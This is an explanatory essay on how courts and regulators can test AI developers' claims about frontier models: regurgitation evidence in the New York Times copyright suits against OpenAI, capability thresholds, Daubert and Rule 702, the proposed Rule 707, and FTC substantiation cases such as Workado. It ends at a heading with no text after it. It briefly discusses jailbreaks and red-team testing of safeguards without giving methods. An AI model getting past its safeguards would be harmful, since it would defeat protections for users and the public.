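# How courts and regulators should test developers' technical claims about frontier models

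## The claims developers make and who has to judge them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a developer is the company that trains one. Developers make technical claims about their models, such as that a model rarely reproduces the text it was trained on, cannot carry out some dangerous task, or has safeguards that stop people from misusing it. Judges have to assess some of these claims to decide lawsuits, and regulators have to assess others to decide what precautions a developer owes the public. Both usually start from evidence that the developer itself produced, about a system that few outsiders can examine.

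### Three kinds of claim

A model has memorized a training text when it has encoded that specific text, which shows as an unusually high probability of producing it. When the model does produce the text, verbatim or nearly so, litigants call this regurgitation. In September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asked a federal court in New York to rule in its favor without a trial in suits by The New York Times and other news publishers. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls regurgitation of the publishers' articles "extremely rare"; the company's expert found 24 instances in a sample of 20 million chat logs. The New York Times disputes the sample, and its *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) asks the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample.

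OpenAI's defense is fair use, which permits some copying without a license. That defense is stronger if little of the copied text reaches the public. In its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), The New York Times seeks "billions of dollars" in damages. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), a ruling for the newspaper could upset the AI industry's business models, and a ruling for OpenAI could weaken publishers' control over how AI companies use their work.

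Capability claims concern what a model can do at its best, and the ones that matter most to regulators are claims that a model can't do something. Anthropic tests each new model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model has CB-1 capabilities but "falls short of the CB-2 threshold". Such judgments help determine which safeguards a model ships with and who may use it without them.

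Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the next version in November. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that the company had not made clear what higher score would have crossed the threshold. Without knowing that score, an outsider who has to judge the company's claim that the model did not cross the threshold cannot refute it.

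Safety claims concern the precautions around a model. Anthropic reports in the same system card that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. In the launch announcement for an earlier version, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic stated more bluntly that it had made the model "safe for general use". These two statements need different handling. The jailbreak statement reports the result of a search, so its worth depends on who searched, for how long and with what skill. The launch statement asserts a property of the product without specifying what would count as unsafe.

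Claims of all three kinds appear in several types of document, and the author's exposure to challenge and legal liability depends on the type. An expert who signs a court declaration does so under penalty of perjury and can expect hostile questioning from the other side. System cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model, are longer and more technical than advertisements but are not subject to such questioning. Risk reports come closest to a formal argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published with redactions, contains a chain of numbered claims, including that "expected harm from known misalignment is low" (misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). A developer that sells shares to the public also describes its technology in securities filings, and investors can sue over misleading statements in them. Readers can seldom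 check public claims using the material published with them. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 such claims and found 21% directly verifiable.

### How a language model works

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It computes these probabilities using weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. A large model can have trillions of them.

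OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its parallel brief against a group of book authors, explains training to the court with a small example. The developer gathers between hundreds of billions and tens of trillions of words of text, removes duplicates and cuts the rest into excerpts. The weights start as random numbers. The model receives an excerpt such as "drink red wine with" and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next word, perhaps 35% to "chicken" and 20% to "beef". An algorithm then compares these probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts the weights a little to narrow the gap.

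Engineers call the gap the loss, and usually measure it as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. If the right word was "beef" and the model gave it a 20% probability, the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.6. An adjustment that raised the probability to 25% would lower the loss to about 1.4. This cycle repeats millions of times over different excerpts, in a stage developers call pretraining. A second stage, post-training, teaches the model to hold a conversation and to refuse certain requests.

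To decide whether a model's finished weights contain a training text, a judge needs evidence about the model's probabilities and outputs. OpenAI tells the court that the model "does not store any particular excerpt" during pretraining. A few pages later it explains that a passage that recurs often enough in the training text, such as the opening of the Gettysburg Address, can become encoded, so that a model given the first words may continue verbatim. These statements are consistent only if "store" means keeping a readable copy. Nobody can find the speech by reading the weights, but the weights can make its exact wording by far the most likely continuation.

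A person or program uses a model by sending it a prompt, the input text. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The software usually picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities. In the wine example, it would pick "chicken" about 35 times in 100. Because each choice affects the ones after it, two runs from the same prompt can produce very different answers. An operator can set the software to always pick the most likely token, which makes the answers much more consistent, but consumer products seldom work that way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, lists inconsistent answers to identical inputs among the shortcomings of current systems.

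A single output is awkward as evidence because it is one draw from a large set of possible outputs. Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer once in every thousand tries. One test will almost certainly miss it, and even a thousand tests have only about a 63% chance of producing it at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). But rare failures add up at scale. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models. If each of them held one conversation at the regurgitation rate its expert found in the news cases, the result would be some 1,200 copied passages. A screenshot of one bad answer refutes a claim that a model never gives such answers, but not a claim that it rarely does.

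### The model and the product

The public seldom uses a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and other software. Any of these additions can change what a user sees without changing the models' weights.

The system prompt is the simplest of them, a block of standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's input. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Filters are separate programs that inspect prompts or answers and block some of them. OpenAI runs one that compares ChatGPT's answers, as the model generates them, with an index of training passages that were prone to regurgitation in internal tests. Web search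 also complicates copyright cases, because a sentence from a news article in a ChatGPT answer may come from the weights or from a web page the system has just fetched. OpenAI therefore treats its browsing service as a second technology with its own legal defense.

Anthropic's releases show how far a model and the product built on it can diverge. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable is open to everyone and blocks many requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes those blocks for vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November release. In June, the original Fable 5 system passed some questions to an older, weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that loosening the biology filter two months later cut these handovers by about 85%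 in the company's tests. By then, a safety test from June would have described an earlier version of the product, although the name had not changed.

A claim has to specify which model and version it covers, with which safeguards, and on what date. Developers do not always do this, even in careful documents. In its system card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one passage as the model with "more permissive safeguards" and in another as the version that "has no safeguards".

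The copyright dispute involves the same ambiguity. A count of regurgitation in ChatGPT logs measures what the model produced after post-training and, in later periods, after the filter. It shows little about what the weights encode. The publishers' experts tested the model more directly, using non-public models and special settings outside ChatGPT, and OpenAI objects that no ordinary user works that way. Both sides may have measured correctly. Which measurement is relevant depends on whether the legal question is about copies inside the model or copies that reach readers.

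### What the developer holds

Outsiders who want to test these claims need resources that the developer has and they lack. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, list seven: the model, the training data, internal documents, logs of how people use the product, expertise, computing power, and software tools for running large tests. Public argument has mostly been about the model and the data, but Cen and colleagues consider expertise, computing power and tools just as important. A plaintiff who receives a model's trillion weights can do very little with them without a machine to run them on.

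To learn how often ChatGPT regurgitated articles before OpenAI installed its filter, someone has to read conversations from that period, which OpenAI holds. The plaintiffs needed a court order to get them, which came in March 2026 and covered 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Many litigants never get that far. A party that asks for access generally has to show why it needs the material, which it often cannot do without having seen it. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof", in which a private company controls the evidence and can demand a justification that only the evidence would supply.

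Regulators and the public also have trouble checking developers' claims. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house, though it also brought in outside testers. Rebuilding a leading model to check how its developer made it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers often use stronger models internally than any they have released. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders "lack reliable ways to judge" whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

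There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. Training methods are trade secrets, detailed descriptions of safeguards can help attackers defeat them, and chat logs contain the private conversations of people who are not parties to the lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues accept that many relevant details should stay confidential and that most readers could not interpret them, so they doubt that publishing more would be enough.

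The developer's advantage also has a limit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, and researchers often cannot trace why a given input led to a given output. Full disclosure would therefore give a court or an agency only the developer's own level of knowledge, which is not high on some questions, especially whether a model will avoid a particular harmful behavior.

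### A court's task and a regulator's

A court resolves a dispute about something that has already happened. The New York cases cover seven OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o mini, but not the company's newer ones. The judge relies on what the two sides present and can order either to hand over evidence, but the court does not routinely run its own tests. It must decide even when the evidence is poor, and the burden of proof settles in advance who loses if the facts stay unclear. OpenAI accepts that the party claiming fair use bears the ultimate burden, but argues that the copyright owner must first identify a market that the copying harmed. At the present stage, the publishers face a still lower bar. OpenAI wins without a trial only if no reasonable jury could find against it on the facts that matter, so the publishers need only show a genuine dispute over those facts.

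A regulator mostly considers future risks, and it can revisit its decisions. In the case of the CB-2 judgment, it would decide whether to let people use the model under the present safeguards, knowing that the answer may change with the next version or a change to a filter. It need not wait until harm is more likely than not, since a one-in-ten chance of helping somebody build a new weapon could justify a precaution. It can also attach conditions and ask for more tests. But acting early may mean relying on limited evidence, while waiting for more may mean acting after the damage is done. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma".

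In principle, a regulator can also demand information without waiting for anyone to sue. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large frontier developers to file confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. New York also makes developers register and renew every two years, while California expects its officials to work out which companies the law covers. This can become circular for models that a company uses only internally, because an agency may need to know a model's computing budget, abilities and uses to establish that the law applies, and may have no power to ask for that information until it has done so.

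## How courts decide whether scientific evidence may be heard

Before an American jury hears an expert witness, the judge decides whether the expert's evidence is reliable enough to admit. Lawyers call this gatekeeping. It usually starts when one side moves to exclude the other side's expert. The judge reads the expert's report, may hold a hearing at which both sides question the expert, and then rules on each opinion separately. If the judge excludes an expert whom a party needs to prove some point, that party may have nothing left for a jury to weigh and can lose without a trial.

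### From Frye to Rule 702

The first American rule for admitting scientific evidence came from a murder case. James Frye wanted a jury in Washington to hear that he had passed an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. In 1923 the appeals court refused to allow it because the technique had not yet gained "general acceptance" among specialists. Under *Frye v. United States*, scientists in the field decided whether a technique was reliable, and the judge only had to find out what they thought.

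Most states have since adopted some version of the later federal test, but California, Illinois, Minnesota, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington still use *Frye* or a close variant. California's courts also exclude speculative opinions, even when they rest on accepted methods. Federal courts apply the federal rule even to claims under state law, and copyright suits go to federal court, so *Frye* matters for AI mainly when someone sues a developer in state court, for example over an injury.

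The US Supreme Court replaced *Frye* for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The company cited more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients, none of which had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the published data. The lower courts excluded the experts' testimony because their methods were not generally accepted. The Supreme Court rejected this test and held that judges must assess for themselves whether the reasoning is scientifically valid and fits the facts in dispute. It suggested five considerations, now called the Daubert factors: whether a method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that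 control its use, and whether it is generally accepted.

The families still lost. When the case went back, the appeals court excluded their experts again. It also added its own consideration, which was whether the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit.

*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) addressed whether an expert's conclusion follows from the data. Robert Joiner, an electrician and smoker with lung cancer, blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts cited a study in which infant mice injected with massive doses developed tumors. The mice had a different kind of cancer, and Joiner was an adult with far lower exposure. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. The court also told appeals courts to defer to trial judges on these rulings, so two judges can treat the same method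 differently and both be upheld.

In the New York copyright cases, an expert for either side could leave a gap between the data and the conclusion by using tests of the weights to estimate what ordinary users see, or by using chat logs to show what the weights encode.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended gatekeeping to experts who rely on experience. A tire had burst, killing a passenger, and the plaintiffs' analyst inferred a manufacturing defect from looking at and feeling the remains. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony. It asked whether his approach could reliably establish why this particular tire failed, and required experts to be as rigorous in court as in their ordinary professional work. The judge may choose which Daubert factors suit the subject. People who test a model's safeguards by trying to defeat them, and whose skill is largely practical, may testify,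 but they have to explain how their experience supports a conclusion about the particular model.

Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, now contains the main requirements. As Uslaner (2026) paraphrases the rule, an expert may give an opinion if it is "more likely than not" that the expert's knowledge will help the court, that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the opinion reliably applies those methods to the case. The party offering the expert must show this. The words "more likely than not" were added in December 2023. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal evidence rules, many courts had been treating these requirements as questions about how much weight to give testimony instead of whether to admit it. In May 2026 the committee recommended seeking public comment on a change that would add the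 same standard to the general rule on admitting evidence.

Admissibility is the judge's decision on whether the jury may hear an opinion, and weight is how much the jury believes it. Suppose an expert sends a model 1,000 prompts drawn at random from a million real ones and estimates how often it copies text. An objection that 5,000 prompts would have given a more precise estimate concerns weight. If the expert instead picked the 1,000 prompts because they had produced copied text in a trial run, the sample cannot support any estimate for ordinary use, and the judge should exclude the estimate. The expert could still testify that the model can copy text. Before 2023, some judges would have admitted both estimates and left the flaw in the second to cross-examination.

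### The Daubert factors as questions about a model

The Supreme Court wrote the factors with laboratory and medical science in mind, but courts can apply them to measurements of language models by turning each factor into a question about the test an expert ran.

| Daubert factor | Question for a measurement of a language model |
|---|---|
| Testing | Could someone else run this test on the same version of the model, and could the result have gone against the party offering it? |
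| Error rate | How often does this test flag text the model never saw, and how often does it miss what is there? |
| Standards | Did the expert fix the prompts, settings, number of attempts and scoring rules before seeing the results? |
| Peer review | Have specialists with no stake in the case examined this method, for this use? |
| General acceptance | Do researchers outside the developers rely on this kind of test for this kind of conclusion? |

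A claim that a model "rarely" copies its training data can't be tested until somebody specifies how long a matching passage must be and how many matches per million conversations would be too many. The expert also has to record which version of the model they tested and with which safeguards. If the developer later deletes the weights, nobody can repeat the test. Asking whether the result could have gone the other way is meant to catch a common fault, in which an expert tries prompts until one works and reports only that one.

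Error rates mislead people more often than the other factors, because even a small rate can produce many false results in a large search. A test with a false-positive rate of 2% wrongly flags 2 in every 100 texts the model never memorized. Suppose an expert applies it to 10,000 articles, of which the model memorized 100. If the test correctly flags 90 of those and wrongly flags 198 of the other 9,900, fewer than a third of the 288 flagged articles were memorized. A judge who hears only that the test is "98% accurate" on unmemorized text would not guess this. The expert needs a rate measured on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. A rate measured on an older model or a different kind of writing may not hold.

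When a developer claims that a model cannot do something, the worrying error is that the test missed an ability the model has. A model may fail a biology test because the testers wrote poor prompts or because it lacks the knowledge, and the result looks the same either way. A developer that offers such a result as proof of safety should be able to say how often the same procedure has missed an ability that better testing later revealed.

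Standards matter because the expert running the test makes many small choices. The expert can turn random sampling on or off, allow one attempt per prompt or a hundred, and set the minimum length of a copied passage at 20 words or 50. None of these choices is wrong in itself, but an expert who makes them after seeing the results can change the answer substantially. A dated written protocol and a complete log of failed attempts take little effort and help protect against this.

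Peer review is a weaker signal in this field than in medicine. Much influential work first appears as a preprint or company report, and developers publish their system cards without outside review. An opposing expert who tests confidential weights under a court's secrecy order may not be allowed to publish the results. *Daubert* did not make publication a condition of admissibility, so judges can reasonably look for a substitute, such as having the other side's expert rerun the code. Peer review of a method also does not cover every use of it. Researchers accept extraction, which means prompting a model until it reproduces training text, as a way to show that memorized text exists, but they may not accept it as an estimate of what the public sees.

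To assess general acceptance, a judge has to decide whose acceptance counts. The people who know most about frontier models often work for the developers or depend on them for access. A test could be standard across the industry because it is good or because it is convenient for companies with products to release. The problem is worse under *Frye*, because acceptance is nearly the whole legal standard and a sound new method for a model released last month may not have had time to gain it.

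### Evidence that a machine produced

Rule 702 governs witnesses. If a police officer runs a face-recognition program and reports the match without knowing how the program works, Rule 702 does not clearly apply, because no expert has given an opinion. The Advisory Committee proposed a new Rule 707 to cover such cases. National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) prints the opening of the draft released for public comment. The draft covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's reliability requirements. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments. Law360's *AI-Generated Evidence Rule Making Way To Public Comment* (2025) gives an example of machine-generated evidence from copyright law, a program's analysis of whether two works are substantially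 similar.

Rule 707 would therefore apply to machine-generated evidence, but most disputes over developers' claims depend on evidence about the models themselves. When OpenAI's expert counts copied passages in ChatGPT logs, for example, a person is giving an opinion about a model, which Rule 702 already covers and Rule 707 would not affect.

LLM-as-judge testing uses one language model to score the outputs of another. An expert might give a second model 10,000 of the first model's answers and have it mark each one as harmful or harmless. The marks are machine output, and the expert's opinion about the first model rests on them. Because an expert is testifying, Rule 702 applies to the whole chain, including the scoring model, and litigants have already challenged an expert on this ground. The judge would want to know how often the scoring model agrees with careful human reviewers, and whether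 it gives the same answer the same mark each time. If a party instead filed the marks through a paralegal who had only run the software, there would be no expert testimony for Rule 702 to govern, which is the gap that Rule 707 addresses.

The proposal drew two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it because, it said, AI output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. The most common complaint was that the proposal was too broad. The American Association for Justice (AAJ), which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, feared that the rule would cover location data and surveillance footage that courts admit every day. The committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, had answered that judges would apply the rule sensibly, to machine output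 that approximates human thinking. AAJ (2026) was "less confident" and noted the "vast difference" between a Google Maps result and a thermometer, the draft's example of a simple instrument.

The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-enterprise law group, supported the aim of the proposed federal rule on AI evidence but opposed its text. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), it argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. The objection has some merit, because a rule that sets conditions for admitting AI output without an expert implies that a party may do without one. But parties can already try to do that under the present rules, which have no clear reliability test for such output.

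Other critics thought the rule unnecessary or badly designed. The law firm Proskauer reports that the Department of Justice, which cast the only vote against publishing the draft, considered the existing rule sufficient and the problem speculative. Proskauer also reports a concern that the cost of technical experts would favor the richer side. In testimony circulated by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness objected to judging algorithms in "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" and wanted standards written for machines.

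The committee took some of this advice. Its revised draft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The accompanying note's suggestions would also help judges in disputes about frontier models, although the rule would not apply to most of those disputes. The note suggests that judges consider whether anyone validated the system in conditions close to those of the case, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether the opponent has access to it. Where nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the note says the judge should usually exclude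 the result unless an expert shows how the system was trained and that it seldom errs, an exception that language models would often need.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided to consult technical experts in the fall rather than put the revised draft out for comment. The Standing Committee, which supervises it, did not advance the rule in June either. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible effective date for any version more than three years away. The committee met in Boston on October 15, and Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) describes a panel there on deepfakes, convincing AI-made fabrications that a separate draft rule addresses. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

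Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has instead proposed extending the hearsay rule to statements by AI (the abstract of his article appears in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). Witnesses generally cannot repeat in court what another person told them, and under his proposal they could not repeat what ChatGPT told them either, unless an exception applied. The Advisory Committee had doubted that this would help, because hearsay law relies on cross-examining the speaker and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin thinks the existing exceptions are well suited to sorting good AI evidence from bad. His proposal, too, is aimed at lay witnesses and would leave expert testimony about a model under Rule 702.

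### What the judges' manual adds

Federal judges can consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* when they face unfamiliar science. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, publishes it with the National Academies. The fourth edition, released at the end of 2025, is the first update since 2011 and has a new chapter on AI by James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court, and the law professor Laurie Hobart. The chapter treats AI as a family of methods rather than one technology, so a judge cannot find "AI" reliable or unreliable in general. The judge has to look at the particular application: what its designers built it to do, what data they trained it on, how accurate it is in conditions like those of the case, and how far outsiders can inspect it.

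This is sound advice, but it suits a system that gives one checkable answer, such as a face match, better than it suits a chatbot. With a chatbot, the judge also needs to know how many times the expert ran each prompt and who decided what counted as a failure. The manual does not bind judges, and its authority is open to political attack. In February 2026 the Federal Judicial Center withdrew the edition's chapter on climate science after Republican state attorneys general complained of bias.

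### England and Germany

Courts in England and Wales rely less on screening expert evidence before it is heard and more on the expert's duties. In civil cases, an expert's duty to the court overrides any obligation to the party who pays. A party needs the court's permission to use an expert. The court can make both sides share one expert, or direct rival experts to meet and write down where they disagree and why. The expert's report must set out any range of opinion on the issue. A developer's expert who knew of a respectable study finding more memorization would therefore have to mention it, whereas an American expert can often wait until asked about it.

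English criminal courts have something closer to the *Daubert* factors. In 2011 the Law Commission, the government's adviser on law reform, recommended a statutory reliability test. The government declined to legislate, and the test's factors went into the criminal courts' rules and practice directions instead. Judges consider the quality of the data, how safely the expert drew inferences from it, whether the opinion properly accounts for the margin of uncertainty, what other specialists think, and whether the expert had complete information. The last factor has no exact counterpart in the *Daubert* list, and it is useful for AI because it requires judges to consider an expert's lack of access explicitly.

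In German civil courts, the judge chooses the expert, frames the questions and directs the work. The parties can object to the expert for bias and ask questions about the report. A party may also hire its own expert, but the court treats that report as part of the party's argument. There is no separate stage for admissibility because a professional judge, not a jury, weighs the evidence. The judge hears everything and explains in the judgment what was convincing. This reduces the contest between hired experts but depends heavily on one appointment, and most people who understand frontier models have ties to a developer. German courts also have narrower powers than American ones to make a company hand over internal documents, and without the model's logs or weights, a neutral expert can test the developer's claims no better than a partisan one.

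In Canada, Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has also drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026). Like Rule 707, these rules concern machine output.

### Whom strict gatekeeping shuts out

There is a strong case for a strict admissibility standard for evidence about language models. Anyone can prompt a model thousands of times, and it will eventually produce something shocking. A jury that sees a page of copied text or a recipe for poison may not ask how many attempts it took. A judge who insists on knowing that number keeps out one kind of junk science. The same scrutiny applies to a developer whose expert tested a model without trying hard to make it fail and reports that nothing went wrong.

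The objection is that a strict standard burdens whichever party lacks the data. Rule 702 requires "sufficient facts or data", and the developer usually has them. An outside expert who could test only the public chatbot, after the developer had installed a filter, will have a small sample and a large gap between the data and the opinion. The developer can then move to exclude the opinion because of a weakness that its own secrecy caused. What Cen and colleagues call the "privatization of proof" would thus hinder a party both when it asks for the evidence and when its expert tries to testify without it.

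English courts have made the opposite mistake of trusting a company's software too readily. Between 1999 and 2015 they convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, on evidence from an accounting system called Horizon. The law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the defendants could not get the records that contained such evidence. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the convictions after finding that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults. A strict admissibility test for the Post Office's claims about its own system would have helped those defendants.

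Whether strict rules on expert evidence favor the company depends on which side has to prove the disputed point. In an injury suit, the plaintiff must prove that the product caused harm, and usually loses if the judge excludes their expert. In the New York copyright cases, OpenAI accepts that it has the ultimate burden of proving fair use. If the judge excluded its expert's count of copied passages, OpenAI would lose its main support for the claim that regurgitation is "extremely rare", and the publishers could dispute that claim without offering a figure of their own.

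Lowering the standard for a party without access would be a poor remedy, because a test with an unknown error rate is uninformative even if the developer withheld the means to measure it. Disclosure rules give judges better options. They can order the developer to produce the logs or the model before ruling on the expert, and they can stop a party from relying on evidence it kept from the other side. The New York Times has requested something close to the second option over the chat sample. The European Union has gone further for injuries and property damage. Its revised product liability directive, which covers software and which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, lets a court presume that a product was defective if the maker fails to disclose evidence the court ordered it to produce. This presumption puts the party that held the missing evidence at a disadvantage without changing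 the scientific standard. But it works only if the claimant can first make a plausible case without that evidence, which may take thousands of tests if the model rarely misbehaves.

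## How regulators decide whether a technical claim is supported

A regulator that holds its own hearing or writes a rule has no jury, and neither *Daubert* nor Rule 702 binds it. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs most federal agencies, lets an agency receive almost any relevant evidence, but a decision after a formal hearing must rest on "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence". When an agency sues in federal court, however, its experts must satisfy Rule 702 like anyone else's.

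Regulators apply different standards to advertisements, safety reports and share prospectuses, even when all three contain the same sentence about a model. They use these standards in place of *Daubert*.

### Substantiation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment, it ruled that a company must have a reasonable basis for any objective claim about its product when it makes the claim. Lawyers call this requirement substantiation. It allows the FTC to win a case by showing that the company's evidence was inadequate at the time, even if later tests support the claim.

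How much evidence a company needs depends on the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and what specialists would consider reasonable. If a company advertises that "tests prove" something, it must have tests that prove it. For health and safety claims, the FTC usually demands "competent and reliable scientific evidence".

Courts have put some limits on how much evidence regulators can require. In 2015 a federal appeals court agreed with the FTC that POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, lacked the clinical trials to support its claims about heart disease and prostate cancer. But the court rejected a blanket requirement of two trials for every such claim, partly because that rule could keep useful information from consumers when one good trial already supported it.

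In litigation, the company has to identify the evidence it relied on, and the FTC has to prove that this evidence was inadequate. The FTC must also prove how customers would understand the claim. That could be hard with a phrase like Anthropic's "safe for general use", which a customer might read as a promise about dangerous answers, a promise about privacy, or no specific promise.

### The Workado case

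Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the marketing copy and other everyday writing that its customers mostly submitted. Students in Norway had trained the model for an undergraduate thesis, to recognize research abstracts written by ChatGPT, and had posted it online with their test results. Workado took its figure from their tests on academic text. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

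The FTC compared this performance to a coin toss, which was a little unfair. If the 74.5% overall accuracy and the 53.2% detection rate for AI texts come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have correctly classified about 96% of the human texts, since the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. A coin toss would have misclassified half of them. The FTC's press release also mistakenly gave the accuracy on general content as "just 53 percent", which was the share of AI texts caught. The advertised figure was still unsupported. But a regulator that mixes up these two measures could badly misjudge a frontier model's safety filter, because if dangerous requests are rare, a filter can miss half of them and still be highly accurate overall.

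Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and in August 2025 the FTC voted 3–0 to approve a final order that imposed no fine. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, which normally lasts 20 years, Workado may not advertise how well its products detect AI content unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The FTC defines this as evidence produced and evaluated objectively by qualified people, using methods their profession accepts as accurate.

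The order also lists the records Workado has to keep:

- the test protocols and the reasons for choosing them
- the test data and where they came from
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the tests
- the reasons for thinking that the test data suit the product's expected uses
- any results that contradict the claim

A developer that claims its chatbot rarely gives dangerous answers could keep nearly the same file, and an investigator could learn a lot from it.

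Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testers. The FTC declined, saying that substantiation can include independent testing but that the order was already adequate. Its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a further duty to post a summary of the supporting evidence on the product's web pages. The final order still refers to such a provision but does not contain one. The order therefore lets FTC staff, but not customers, demand to see Workado's evidence.

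The case was easy because the evidence against the claim was already on the internet. The FTC has had to look further in other AI cases. It alleged that IntelliVision advertised its face-recognition software as trained on millions of faces but had used images of only about 100,000 people. It also alleged that DoNotPay sold a "robot lawyer" without ever testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. Both companies settled. These cases establish that a company needs relevant tests, but not how many attempts a tester should make to get past a chatbot's safeguards, or how rare a failure must be. The standards for AI performance claims are still developing, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to require information about a model's training as well as its testing (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, 2025).

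### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, as part of an investigation that began in the summer, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. An FTC spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and requests marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. To judge whether a claim was substantiated, investigators can compare what a company told its customers with what its own tests had found by then.

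On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies received similar demands, but the agency did not name them. The FTC uses these demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, and it had announced no charges against either company by early December. A group of state attorneys general went further and sued OpenAI on the day the subpoenas went out, alleging that it broke consumer protection laws by misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

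### California and New York

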